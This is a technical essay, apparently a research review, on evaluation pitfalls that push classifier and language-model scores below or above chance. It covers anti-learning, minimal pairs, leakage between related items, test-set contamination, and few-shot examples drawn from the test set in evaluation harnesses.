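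Kowalczyk (2007), in *Classification of Anti-learnable Biological and Synthetic Data*, built datasets that break this assumption. Each item records the gains and losses of several players in a game. In a positive item, one player wins a lot and the others each lose a little, while in a negative item, one player loses a lot and the others each gain a little. With four players, the two kinds of positive item might be (3, −1, −1, −1) and (−1, 3, −1, −1), and the two kinds of negative item (1, 1, −3, 1) and (1, 1, 1, −3). The similarity of two items is the sum of their values multiplied player by player. It is −4 for two different items of the same class and 4 for a positive and a negative item. An item of a kind missing from the training set therefore looks like the wrong class.

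Kowalczyk proved that this produces below-chance scores even when the training and test items are independent samples from the population. One simulation had 200 kinds of item, half of them positive. Ten training items can cover at most ten kinds, so if all kinds are equally common, the theorem implies that the AUROC (with a suitable way of handling ties) cannot be above 0.1. The scores become good as the training set grows to include most kinds. Almost every small sample misleads the classifier here, unlike in the earlier example of two overlapping bell curves.

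The evidence from real data is weaker. Kowalczyk found average AUROCs below 0.5 for a range of classifiers that used the activity of 9,857 genes to predict which patients with oesophageal cancer would respond to treatment. But there were only 25 patients, so the AUROC would vary by about 0.12 either way even if the genes carried no information. Repeating the analysis with other classifiers and folds doesn't reduce this variation, because it uses the same patients.

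Roadknight and colleagues tried to tell stage 2 from stage 3 colorectal tumours with five types of classifier, three sets of measurements and three ways of splitting the data. Average accuracy was between 43% and 47% for each way of splitting. They reported that reversing the answers gave accuracies of about 55–59%. But in each case they reversed the lowest-scoring classifier, so these figures are too high if the low scores were partly luck.

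### XOR and the number of folds

*Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-Learning Datasets* (Roadknight, Rattadilok and Aickelin, 2020) tested three classifiers on larger versions of XOR. Two of the datasets contain all 256 combinations of eight binary inputs, labelled by a chain of XOR operations. The third dataset is a Hadamard matrix, a table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of the columns. The classifier has to predict the last column from the others. Two rows with the same label use one of their agreements on the last column, so they agree in one fewer of the other columns than two rows with different labels do. Items from opposite classes are therefore more similar than items from the same class, as in Kowalczyk's game.

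Roadknight and colleagues varied the number of folds from four to 256, which is leave-one-out for the XOR datasets. Naive Bayes, a classifier that adds up the evidence from each feature separately, never scored above 50% and scored 0% under leave-one-out on all three datasets. The support vector machine also never scored above 50%, and it fell well below 50% as the number of folds increased. A small neural network scored above 90% with few folds but well below 50% with many. All the classifiers scored above 50% on their own training data.

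Fixed-total dependence is enough to explain the naive Bayes result. In the XOR dataset that uses all eight inputs, 128 patterns are true and 128 are false, and each input is 1 in exactly half of each class. Holding out a true pattern leaves 127, and each of its input values occurs in 63 of them, slightly less than half. Each value still occurs in exactly half of the false patterns. All eight inputs and the class counts therefore slightly favour "false", so naive Bayes misclassifies the held-out pattern. If the training and test patterns were independent random draws from the 256, naive Bayes would average about 50%.

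The neural network's scores are harder to explain. Roadknight and colleagues suggest that a large difference between leave-one-out and fewer folds indicates too little data. But the network did worse under leave-one-out, when it trained on 255 patterns, than with four folds, when it trained on only 192. In the 2013 study, a network trained on a 12-input version of XOR followed a more usual pattern. It was about 90% accurate with most of the 4,096 combinations, fell below 50% as the sample shrank, and approached 50% when very little data remained.

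Görgen and colleagues describe anti-learning as independent of any particular design or validation scheme, and list it separately from their own example. Kowalczyk's theorem supports this distinction because it applies to independent samples, but the naive Bayes results do not, since they depend on holding out patterns from a complete, balanced set. Even so, in both accounts the training set lacks items that resemble the test item and share its label, and the remaining items suggest the wrong answer. A small random sample in Kowalczyk's game will probably lack such items, while the split in the counterbalanced experiment removes enough of them to leave the wrong pattern in the majority.

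### Minimal pairs

In the eight-input XOR dataset, changing any one input reverses the label, so each item's nearest neighbors all belong to the other class. Many language benchmarks contain similar items by design. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) defines a minimal pair as two sequences that differ in a single token (a word or part of a word), one acceptable and the other not. For example, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" is acceptable, but replacing "are" with "is" makes it ungrammatical. The BLiMP benchmark has 1,000 such pairs for each of 67 grammatical patterns.

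The standard score for these benchmarks is how often a language model assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability than its partner. This involves no training on the benchmark, so there is no train-test split and the pairing can't bias the score. But some researchers also train classifiers on the same sentences. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) describes "minimal pair probing", in which a classifier learns to tell the sentences apart from a model's internal activations. The classifier's score can then depend on how the evaluator divides the pairs between the training and test sets.

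When leave-one-out evaluation of a nearest-neighbour classifier holds out the sentence with "are", the most similar training sentence is usually its partner with "is". The classifier copies the partner's label, which is wrong. If every sentence is closest to its partner, the classifier scores 0%, however clearly the activations distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

Random folds reduce the effect only a little. With ten folds, about one sentence in ten is in the same fold as its partner, so the classifier has to judge it from other sentences. If it classifies about half of these test sentences correctly, its overall score is 5%. With two folds, the score is 25%. Keeping both members of each pair in the same fold removes the effect, because the classifier never trains on the partner of a test sentence. The expected score is then 50% if the activations carry no information about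 grammar.

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) trained a probe to detect conflicts between the text in a prompt and what a language model had memorised. The data came from NQ-Swap, a question-answering dataset that stores each example in two versions, one with a conflict and one without. Randomly splitting the versions between training and test sets gave an accuracy of 24.4% on activations from the model's eighth layer. Keeping both versions of each example in the same set raised it to 56%, and the best layer reached about 88%. The random split would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a layer.

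Reversing the probe's answers would have raised its score on the random split to 75.6% but would not have made it a better detector, because the reversed probe would have been right on only 44% of entirely new examples. The below-chance score shows that the probe recognised each example from its other version in the training set, which doesn't help when the training set contains no other version.

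The same caution applies to Kowalczyk's proposed remedy for anti-learning, which is to run a second cross-validation within the training set and reverse the classifier if it scores below 0.5. This works in the winner-and-loser game, where new items are also misleading. But if the second cross-validation separates minimal pairs, it could reverse a working classifier.

### Same-label and opposite-label relatives

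When a split separates related items, the score generally falls if their labels are opposite and rises if their labels are the same, as with exact duplicates. This assumes the classifier can detect the resemblance and treats similar items alike. A classifier that uses only sentence length, for example, may not detect that two sentences are paired.

The size of the effect depends on how many test items have relatives in the training set and how often their labels match. Suppose 40% of test items have a close relative in training, and a nearest-neighbour classifier always copies the relative's label. If the classifier is right about 70% of the other items, it will score 42% when all the relatives have the opposite label and 82% when they all have the same label. If half the relatives have the same label and half have the opposite, it will score 62%, so the relatives lower its score but don't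 push it below chance.

Teaching slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health, *MVPA 6*, accordingly require training and test data to be independent, or any dependence to be balanced between the classes. Balance over the whole dataset is not enough. Suppose a source contributes m positive and m negative items that all resemble each other equally. Holding out one positive item leaves m − 1 positive relatives and m negative ones. A classifier that copies the label of a randomly chosen relative is right with probability

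(m − 1) / (2m − 1).

When one item is held out of a group with equal numbers from two classes, the share of the remaining items with the same label is 0% for a pair, 33% for two items per class, 44% for five and 49.5% for 50. A classifier that takes a majority vote among the remaining items scores 0% at any group size. In Görgen and colleagues' experiment, the four trials with a value of 10 form such a group, with two from each condition. Holding out one of them leaves one trial with the same label and two with the opposite label.

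## Shared items and groups that raise scores

A group that contributes items to only one class has the opposite effect. Suppose ten films supply all the favourable reviews in a dataset and ten other films supply all the unfavourable ones. With random folds, for most test reviews, the training set contains other reviews of the same film, all with the same label. A classifier can then score well by recognising films from their characters and plots, even if it learns nothing about praise or criticism.

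Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2018) call such groups nested subclasses in *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses*. In their simplest example, each of two classes consists of four clusters of points. The two class averages are almost identical, yet a linear classifier scores 70.9% in two-fold cross-validation. They then formed new classes, each containing two clusters from each original class. The average score across the 18 ways to do this was 71.1%, so the score depended little on which clusters belonged to which class. Every cluster had points in both folds, so even a small accidental difference between the classes would have appeared in both.

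The same problem appeared in EEG recordings from 20 people who looked at pictures. Given only the face trials from ten people and only the house trials from the other ten, a classifier distinguished faces from houses with 82.4% accuracy. To see how much of this came from recognising individuals, the researchers formed new classes, each with five people from the face group and five from the house group. Accuracy averaged 78.5% over 1,000 such regroupings, and 90% of the scores lay between 74.6% and 82.2%. Telling people apart was therefore enough to produce most of the original score, and the pictures added about four percentage points.

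A score of 70% on these recordings would have been lower than almost all of the regrouped scores, but an evaluator who compared it with the usual chance level of 50% would not have noticed a problem.

### Few groups and many features

Jamalabadi and colleagues explain the bias by dividing each measurement into three parts:

y = class average + group deviation + noise.

The group deviation is the same for every item in a group, such as every trial from one person. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance within a class that comes from differences between groups. If σ_S² is the variance of the group deviations and σ_W² is the variance of the noise, then

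ICC = σ_S² / (σ_S² + σ_W²).

Suppose the two populations have the same average, and the dataset contains K groups from each. The averages of the sampled groups will still differ by accident, typically by an amount proportional to σ_S/√K. When each group has items on both sides of the split, the training and test sets share this accidental difference. The expected accuracy of a linear classifier is then

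1 − (1/π) · arctan √(2(K/ICC − 1)).

With an ICC of zero, the formula gives 50%. With an ICC of 0.1, it gives 55% for two groups per class and 52% for ten. More groups reduce the bias because their deviations average out.

The formula uses only one number per item, its position along the line between the class averages. With more features, the classes differ by accident in more ways, and each difference helps the classifier a little. Suppose there are 100 independent features, each with an ICC of 0.1, and many items in every group. A classifier that assigns items to the nearer class average would score about 94% with two groups per class, 76% with ten and 62% with 50. Jamalabadi and colleagues also found in simulations that the bias grew with more features and fewer groups.

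Holding out one whole group from each class at a time removes this bias. The bias remains if the classes are only made equal in size, because every group still belongs to only one class.

### Five leaks compared

In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) deliberately added five kinds of leakage to analyses of brain connectivity, a measure of how activity in different brain regions varies together. They predicted age, performance on a reasoning test and attention problems in four datasets of young people. Their main measure was the correlation r between predicted and actual values, which is about zero when a model has no predictive power. The results below are for one dataset of roughly 400 to 600 people.

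| | Age | Reasoning | Attention problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| r without leakage | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Change from selecting features on the whole dataset | +0.03 | +0.17 | +0.47 |
| Change from duplicating 20% of the people | +0.04 | +0.14 | +0.28 |
| Change from splitting families between training and test sets | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Change from confound regression on the whole dataset | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.06 |

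The fifth leak, correcting the whole dataset for differences between scanning sites, changed r by no more than 0.01. Confound regression was the only leak that consistently lowered performance across the four datasets, which agrees with Snoek and colleagues' results.

Feature selection had the largest effect because it used the test labels. Some connections will correlate with attention problems by chance, and selecting connections on the whole dataset favours those whose chance correlation also holds in the test set. The effect was small for age, where the real signal was already strong.

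Rosenblatt and colleagues also calculated q², which is negative when a model's squared error is larger than that of always predicting the average. For attention problems, q² was −0.13 without leakage and 0.22 with leaky feature selection. An evaluator who took a negative score as a sign of leakage would have suspected the correct analysis and trusted the leaky one. The score can be negative without leakage because the predictions of a model that has learned only noise still vary, which adds error.

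Small samples made the effects harder to predict. In random subsamples of 100 people from the largest dataset, splitting families changed r for the reasoning test by −0.34 to +0.25. With 400 people, the range was −0.12 to +0.13. These figures come from single runs of cross-validation, so much of the variation is probably noise from the choice of folds.

Inflated scores can go unnoticed for years. Rosenblatt and colleagues describe a 2017 paper, by then cited 254 times, on predicting suicidal thoughts in young people. Other researchers showed that its model had no predictive power once they removed the leak in feature selection, and the paper has since been retracted.

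### Test questions in a language model's training data

Contamination gives a language model test questions together with their answers, much as same-label duplicates do. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) provided early evidence of its effect by testing twelve models, including several versions of GPT-3 and the first LLaMA, on datasets released before and after each model's training data was collected. The models beat a majority baseline, which always gives the most common answer, far more often on the earlier datasets. On later datasets with no sign of contamination, they rarely beat it by a statistically significant margin. Contamination may therefore have lifted some chance-level scores above chance. However, the study had few later datasets, and its results are limited evidence about today's much stronger models.

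More recent experiments contaminate models deliberately, so researchers know what each model has seen. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Up to ten copies had little effect on the scores, but at around 100 copies the scores jumped close to the maximum. The models had memorised solutions without learning to solve the problems, so their scores fell back to almost zero, the same as for uncontaminated models, when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

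Later training can weaken the effect of contamination. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) studied models that were given five copies of a test set early in training. Their scores rose at first, but the advantage faded as they trained on other data. Additional training to follow instructions or solve problems could bring some of it back, with a gap of up to 4% in the smallest model. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found that models could forget contaminated questions, although 144 repetitions still had a detectable effect after much more training.

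Contamination late in training can raise scores substantially. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared two versions of a seven-billion-parameter model on six benchmarks. The version trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5%, while the version trained on about 10,000 clean examples and three copies of the benchmarks averaged 53.3%.

Such comparisons cannot fully separate memorised answers from what a model learns by practising on similar problems. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoided this problem by using 2,048 invented programming tasks, each with four options and a right answer determined by an arbitrary private fact. Singh trained two versions of each model and gave each version the facts for a different half of the tasks, so exactly one version had seen the fact for any given task.

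Without the facts, the models scored about 25%, the chance level. After seeing the facts 64 times in training, they scored between 28% and 36%, a gain of 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. Most of the gain remained when Singh reworded the tasks, unlike in the MATH experiment, probably because the private fact still gave the answer after rewording, while a memorised solution to one maths problem is of little use once its numbers change. The gains varied by model and programming language, so there is no standard amount to subtract from a contaminated score.

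In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues looked for contamination in four publicly available base models, which have not yet had instruction training. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it continue writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set with the correct answers, none of which were in the prompt. Across all its outputs, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

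Qin and colleagues then recalculated the scores on 20 benchmarks, marking every reproduced item wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, taking it from first place to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0% to 76.5%. The drop could be larger or smaller than the amount contamination added to the score, because ERNIE might have answered some of the reproduced items correctly without having seen them, and it may have memorised others that it did not reproduce.

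The recalculation also produced a score below chance. On OpenBookQA, where each question has four options and chance is 25%, ERNIE's score fell from 98.6% to 14.2%. It fell this low because the recalculation marks reproduced questions wrong, so 85% of the questions could no longer count as correct. A check for below-chance scores would not have flagged the original 98.6%.

### What developers disclose

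Outside evaluators often can't search a model's training data, so they depend on developers to report how much it overlaps with the tests. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang et al., 2025) examined 30 models with results published before September 2024 and found that only nine had either open training data or adequate published information about overlap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan et al., 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it assessed disclosed overlap adequately. The two studies used different criteria and covered different companies, so the figures don't show that disclosure got worse.

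Some developers publish partial information. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from some of the benchmark's software problems. Models that had seen the problems were more likely to solve them. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro scores*, a blog post by ddxgz, quotes a footnote in which Anthropic wrote that its screening had flagged signs of memorisation on some problems, but that Claude Opus 4.7 kept its lead over Opus 4.6 with those problems excluded. The blogger objected that Anthropic gave neither a list of the flagged problems nor a score without them.

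Even when the training data is available, the result of a search for overlap depends on how overlap is defined. *HRM-Text* (2026) searched a small language model's training data for passages from the benchmark questions. It found a statistically significant effect on one reading benchmark, DROP, when it looked for matching sequences of 13 tokens, but not when it required 20.

### Test text without the answers

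Overlap doesn't always raise scores. Some benchmarks publish their test questions without labels, and competitors may train a language model on this text before fitting a classifier. *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (Dubey, 2024) tested whether this gives an unfair advantage on 25 text classification tasks.

For each task, Dubey drew a labelled training set, a test set and an extra set of unlabelled texts. He first trained one copy of the model on the extra texts and another on the test texts without their labels. He then trained both to classify using the same labelled examples and scored them on the test set. Training on the extra texts improved average accuracy by 2.2 to 6.3 percentage points over no additional training, depending on the model and sample size. Using the test texts instead of the extra texts changed average accuracy by only −0.39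 to +0.48 points. The average effect of this switch was positive for 12 tasks and negative for 13, and always smaller than one point.

Dubey repeated the comparison with one model trained on the texts for longer, and separately with a larger model that answered without labelled examples. Dubey found no advantage from using the test texts in either experiment. The result applies to this particular use of unlabelled text, but Dubey cites work by Moscovich and Rosset in which preprocessing tabular data without labels could bias scores in either direction.

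### When the effects cancel

A dataset can also contain both related items that raise the score and related items that lower it. For example, WinoGrande, one of the benchmarks that Qin and colleagues used, contains pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. If someone collected sentences like these from several websites, the dataset might also include exact duplicates. Random folds would then separate both the pairs, which can lower the score, and the duplicates, which can raise it.

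Suppose an evaluator tests a nearest-neighbour classifier on 1,000 items from two equally frequent classes. When a test item has a relative in the training set, the classifier always copies that relative's label. Otherwise, it does no better than guessing.

| Relative in the training set | Test items | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate with the same label | 300 | 300 |
| Partner with the opposite label | 300 | 0 |
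| None | 400 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 |

The score is 50%, exactly chance, although 60% of the test items have a duplicate or partner in the training set. Removing all the duplicates and partners would also leave a score of 50%, so the total score does not show the problem.

More generally, let s be the share of test items with a same-label relative, o the share with an opposite-label relative and c the share with neither. If the classifier's accuracy on the unrelated items is a, its overall score is

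s + c·a.

Since s + o + c = 1, the score is below 50% only when

o − s > c(2a − 1).

If 40% of the test items are unrelated and the model gets 70% of those right, the score falls below chance only when opposite-label partners outnumber same-label duplicates by more than 16% of the test set. Scoring the three kinds of item separately makes both problems visible, because accuracy is 100% on the duplicates, 0% on the partners and 70% on the unrelated items.

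## Few-shot examples drawn from the test set

That nearest-neighbour classifier takes its training items from the benchmark itself. A frozen language model, whose parameters no longer change, usually learns nothing from the benchmark during the test. Without few-shot examples, deleting a question doesn't change the model's answers to the others, so the mechanisms behind Kohavi's majority rule and the counterbalanced brain scans can't explain a below-chance score.

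Brain decoding is more exposed to these mechanisms, partly because its datasets are small. In a study of median size, with 89 samples, each held-out item is more than 1% of the data, whereas MATH has 5,000 problems and BLiMP has 67,000 sentence pairs. Brain signals are also weak, so a small downward bias can bring the score for a region that supports 55% accuracy below 50%. A language model that gets 90% of two-option questions right would have to lose more than 40 points to score below chance.

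A brain-decoding study with ten folds and 20 participants fits 200 classifiers for each brain region, and some of them will score badly by luck. An evaluation harness doesn't fit any classifiers, although an evaluator who runs many models on many tasks will also see some unlucky scores. Brain researchers choose the training trials, so they can correct a bad split and repeat the analysis. Evaluators of a language model can't change its training data, where the main risk is contamination, which mostly raises scores.

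Few-shot examples are the exception, because they act as a very small training set inside the prompt. If a harness draws them from the test set and excludes only the current question, each question gets its examples from the other n − 1 items. This is leave-one-out sampling, even though the harness doesn't train a model.

### Where harnesses look for examples

The research group EleutherAI maintains lm-evaluation-harness, which evaluators use to run language models on many benchmarks. Its *Task Configuration Reference* says that the default is to use no examples and have no few-shot split. If an evaluator asks for examples without naming a split, the code in *Task Class* takes them from the training items, or from the validation items if there are no training items. If there are neither, it uses test items and logs a warning that this "is not recommended", but continues the run.

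The same overlap can occur without that warning. *Your First Task*, the official lm-evaluation-harness tutorial, explains that the harness evaluates on the validation items when a task has no test split. If the task has no training split either, the harness also takes the few-shot examples from the validation items.

Both complete example tasks in the tutorial specify only a test split, so anyone who copied one and set the number of few-shot examples to five would draw those examples from the test set. In the tutorial's version of BoolQ, every answer is "yes" or "no", so a model could copy the more frequent one. The other task, GSM8K, consists of maths problems with numerical answers, so it has no common label to copy.

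A harness also has to keep each question out of its own examples. In a copy of older EleutherAI code hosted by Hugging Face, when the basic task class had no training items, it drew one extra example, removed the current item if it was among them, and kept the requested number. This is equivalent to sampling only from the other items. The current code passes the question to the sampler for exclusion only if the few-shot split and the test split have the same name. If no few-shot split is named, the two match only if another part of the code fills in the name. If they don't match, a question could appear among its own examples with its answer.

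Lighteval, a harness from the company Hugging Face, works similarly. According to Hugging Face's *Tasks*, it looks for few-shot examples in a training split, then in a validation split, and can fall back on the evaluation split. Since it evaluates on validation items by default, the questions and examples would come from the same items if a dataset had no training split. The documentation does not specify whether Lighteval leaves the current question out of its own examples.

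Composer, a library for training neural networks, draws all its few-shot examples from the dataset under evaluation. MosaicML's *Source code for composer.datasets.in_context_learning_evaluation* describes a random selection that excludes the current item and differs from question to question. Composer caps the number of examples at one fewer than the number of items in the dataset, so each question could come with every other item in the benchmark. MosaicML has since deprecated this code and moved it to llm-foundry, another of its projects.

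Excluding the current item does not exclude its duplicates. The older EleutherAI code compared whole records, so a second copy of a question with a different ID would have stayed in the prompt. FlexEval, a harness from SB Intuitions, compares only the inputs. If an example has the same input as the test question, FlexEval draws again, and after a set number of failed attempts it stops with an error message about a data leak.

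### The score of a model that copies labels

Take a balanced two-class benchmark with n items, and a model that ignores the question and gives whichever label is more frequent in its examples. As with a balanced group of related items, once the harness has set the current item aside, the share of the remaining items with the same label is

(n/2 − 1) / (n − 1).

With 20 items, this is 9 out of 19, so the copying model would score 47.4% with one random example in the prompt. With five examples, the model is right if at least three of them share the test item's label. Of the 11,628 ways to choose five items from 19, 5,166 meet that condition, which gives a score of 44.4%. The table shows the expected scores for other sizes.

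| Examples in the prompt | 20 items | 100 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.4% | 49.5% | 49.95% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 49.0% | 49.91% |
| 15 | 33.3% | 48.3% | 49.84% |
| All other items | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row is Kohavi's majority rule again. The other rows are much closer to 50% because a few random examples are only weak evidence of which label is more common among the remaining items. When the number of examples k is odd and much smaller than n, the score falls short of 50% by roughly 0.4√k/n. Doubling the benchmark's size halves the shortfall, but doubling the number of examples increases it by only about 40%.

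An evaluator could not detect this in a single run. With 20 items and five examples, the shortfall is 5.6 percentage points, but chance moves the score by about 11 points either way. With 1,000 items, the shortfall is 0.09 points and the variation is 1.6 points. Repeating the run with new random examples would eventually reveal the bias, but the shortfall would reach twice the sampling error only after about 16 runs with 20 items, or about 1,100 runs with 1,000 items.

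The model in this calculation is also a worst case, because it never uses the question. Suppose another model answers 80% of the questions from their content, gets 90% of those right, and copies the majority label on the other 20%. With 20 items and five examples, it would score 80.9%, compared with 82% if its examples came from an independent source. Leave-one-out sampling can take a model below chance only if it has learned almost nothing from the content.

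The calculation also applies to benchmarks with more options. If the right answers to 20 multiple-choice questions are spread equally over the letters A to D, only four of the other 19 questions share the current question's letter. A model that copied the letter from one random example would score 21.1%, compared with 25% by chance. Tasks with open-ended answers don't have this problem unless the same answers recur.

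Putting the current item back in the pool would remove this bias. Exactly half of the pool would then share the test item's label, so the copying model would average 50%. But this would be a poor remedy, because with 20 items and five examples, a quarter of the questions would appear in their own prompts. A model that recognised its question and copied the answer, and otherwise copied the majority label, would score 58.3%. With 1,000 items, it would score 50.2%.

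A better solution is to put equal numbers of each label in every prompt, which leaves no majority label for the model to copy. Evaluation software may not offer this. A copy of the example sampler from lmms-eval, a harness for models that handle images and video as well as text, is hosted on Hugging Face. It contains a class named BalancedSampler, but the class is an empty placeholder with a note about what it should do.

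### How far models follow the labels in a prompt

In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao and colleagues reported that GPT-3 favoured answers that were frequent in the prompt, which they called majority label bias. It also favoured answers near the end of the prompt, and this recency bias could outweigh the majority label bias. When a single negative example came after a majority of positive ones, nearly 90% of its predictions were negative.

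Recency bias makes leave-one-out sampling less harmful. If the examples are in random order, a model that copies only the last example's label would score the same as with a single example. With 20 items, that score would be 47.4%.

More recent experiments found that models can respond very unevenly to changes in label counts. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters on simple tasks, such as deciding whether "barks, fetches sticks" describes a dog or a cat. With eight examples balanced between the labels, the models got 51–86% of the dog descriptions right. When all eight examples had the label "cat", they got at most 12% right. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the six, scored 42% with seven "cat" examples and 0% with eight.

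Liu counted only the dog descriptions, so these are not below-chance scores for a whole benchmark. A model that always answers "cat" gets every cat description right, so it would score 50% on a balanced test. Leave-one-out sampling lowers the total only because prompts in which all the examples have the wrong label are slightly more common than prompts in which they all have the right one. With 20 items and five examples, all the examples have the wrong label in 2.2% of prompts and the right one in 1.1%. A model that followed its examples only when they all agreed, and otherwise guessed, would score 49.5%, compared with 44.4% for a model that always copies the majority.

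The format of the prompt also matters. Liu found that for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, the gap between balanced and one-label examples fell to 18 points when the prompt used the model's chat template, the standard layout for conversations. Instruction-trained models without a template had gaps of 52 to 87 points. Another instruction-trained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, showed the reverse pattern with its template, so the effect is not consistent across models. The prompt-building code in lm-evaluation-harness leaves chat templates off by default.

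Zhao and colleagues proposed calibration, which measures how strongly a prompt favours each label before the model sees a real question, then adjusts the answers to compensate. In Liu's experiments, calibration corrected the bias in an arithmetic task but left a 40-point gap in the dog-and-cat task.

Larger commercial models also follow label frequencies. *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of positive examples in prompts that asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to identify malignant skin lesions and, in chest X-rays, collapsed lungs. The models' positive predictions rose almost linearly with the share of positive examples, although earlier work had suggested that newer models might resist majority label bias. The study omits Claude's X-ray results because the model declined to answer so often. Because these models respond gradually to the share of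 positive examples, they are closer to the majority copier than Liu's models are, though they still use the images.

The bias can also run in only one direction. Some harnesses score open-ended tasks with a language model judge, which compares another model's answer with a reference answer and accepts or rejects it. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B as a judge, with four solved examples of judging in its prompt. They kept 200 answers from each of two video question-answering benchmarks fixed and changed only the examples.

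| Judge's examples | Answers accepted, NExT-QA | Answers accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One "yes", three "no" | 58% | 64% |
| Two of each, first set | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| Two of each, second set | 55% | 66% |
| Three "yes", one "no" | 86% | 83% |
| Human verdicts for comparison | 56.5% | 63.5% |

The judge became far too lenient when most of the examples were "yes", but it did not become strict when an equally large majority were "no". Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tended to accept answers, so the "yes" examples reinforced this tendency while the "no" examples had to overcome it. Only one set of examples had three "yes" verdicts, and it also had a different mix of question types. In a smaller comparison with one example per prompt, "yes" examples again produced higher scores than "no" examples, by 5 points on one benchmark and 7 on the other. One of these "yes" sets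 had the usual mix of question types.

Leave-one-out sampling lowers a model's score half as much if the model is biased toward the majority label in only one direction rather than both. If a model answers "yes" whenever most of its five examples are "yes" and guesses otherwise, then on a balanced set of 20 items it would be right on about 72.2% of the "yes" items and 22.2% of the "no" items, for an overall score of 47.2%.

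None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of the bias in those models is uncertain. However, the calculations show that even a model that only copied would lose less than a tenth of a point with five random examples from a balanced benchmark of 1,000 items.

### Examples chosen by similarity

That limit applies to randomly chosen examples. Many systems instead search a pool for solved items similar to the current question, because these often help more. When the pool is the test set, the items most similar to the question matter far more than the size of the benchmark.

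Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items in 50 groups of 20, and each group has its own template, with ten positive and ten negative items. A search for similar items will mostly return items from the question's own group. If it returns five of the other 19 at random, a model that copies the majority label scores 44.4%, as it would on a benchmark of 20 items. If it returns all 19, the model scores 0%. Xu and colleagues found evidence that models respond to label frequencies within groups. When malignant examples were more common for one range of skin tones than for another, the models' predictions for the two groups differed by up to 30 percentage points.

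Minimal pairs are the extreme case. The search for an example to accompany "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" would probably return the ungrammatical version with "is", labelled "unacceptable". A model that copied the label would be wrong. But a more capable model might infer from the one-word difference that the test sentence must be acceptable, and it would score 100% if it did this for every pair. The retrieved example reveals the answer in both cases, and the score depends on how the model uses it. Similarly, Austin and colleagues' dummy predictor used a leak that usually lowers scores to get a perfect AUROC.

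Models may not learn from examples as ordinary classifiers do. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small language models cannot reverse the meanings of labels to match examples with inverted labels. A misleading partner may therefore have little effect on a model that has already learned what "acceptable" means. Liu's results suggest that examples do influence models when they all have the same label, and Liu warns that methods for selecting examples may return such a set. In one test, adding an example with the correct label just before the question raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while adding it at the start of the prompt had no effect.

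Some methods deliberately choose examples whose labels are likely to match the test question's. *Learn to Select* (2025) proposes fine-tuning a small language model on training data to estimate how likely each label is for the test question and for the candidate examples. The method then selects examples that resemble the question and have similar estimates. This is legitimate when the estimates come from separate training data. If the small model were fine-tuned on the test set instead, it could memorise the test labels, and the examples in the prompt would tend to share the question's correct label, revealing the answer.

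In the reported example of this kind of overlap, the score was too high. *The Eval Set That Started Leaking Into Your Prompt* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes a team whose benchmark score rises for four quarters while its users become no more satisfied. The team discovers that its few-shot examples come from the same file as its test questions, so the model can copy the answer to a very similar question. This is a single anecdote, but a high score is to be expected when similar questions usually have the same answer.

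None of these works reports a below-chance benchmark score caused by drawing few-shot examples from the test set, but none was designed to find one, so such cases may exist. They would be most likely with small balanced benchmarks, prompts that contain a large part of the dataset, and searches that return items with the opposite label.

### The same examples for every question

Many evaluations avoid the problem by using one fixed set of examples. *Retriever*, part of the documentation for the AISBench harness, calls this the most common choice. The lmms-eval code also has an option to take the first few items of a split. A comment in the code recommends this option for benchmarks with a standard set of examples, such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge.

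Examples from a separate split carry no information about which test question comes next. A model that copies their majority label will give the same answer to every question and score exactly 50% on a balanced test. However, one misleading set of examples affects every question, so the errors no longer average out within a run.

Ahmad and colleagues tested a video model on NExT-QA with five different examples, one at a time, and its accuracy ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% depending on the example. The best example appeared to raise accuracy by 16 points over the result without examples, but the average gain across all five was 5.9 points and was not statistically significant. The judge was given the same examples as the video model, so part of the range comes from changes in the marking. The 18-point range is still more than three times the leave-one-out shortfall for a model that copies five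 examples from a set of 20.

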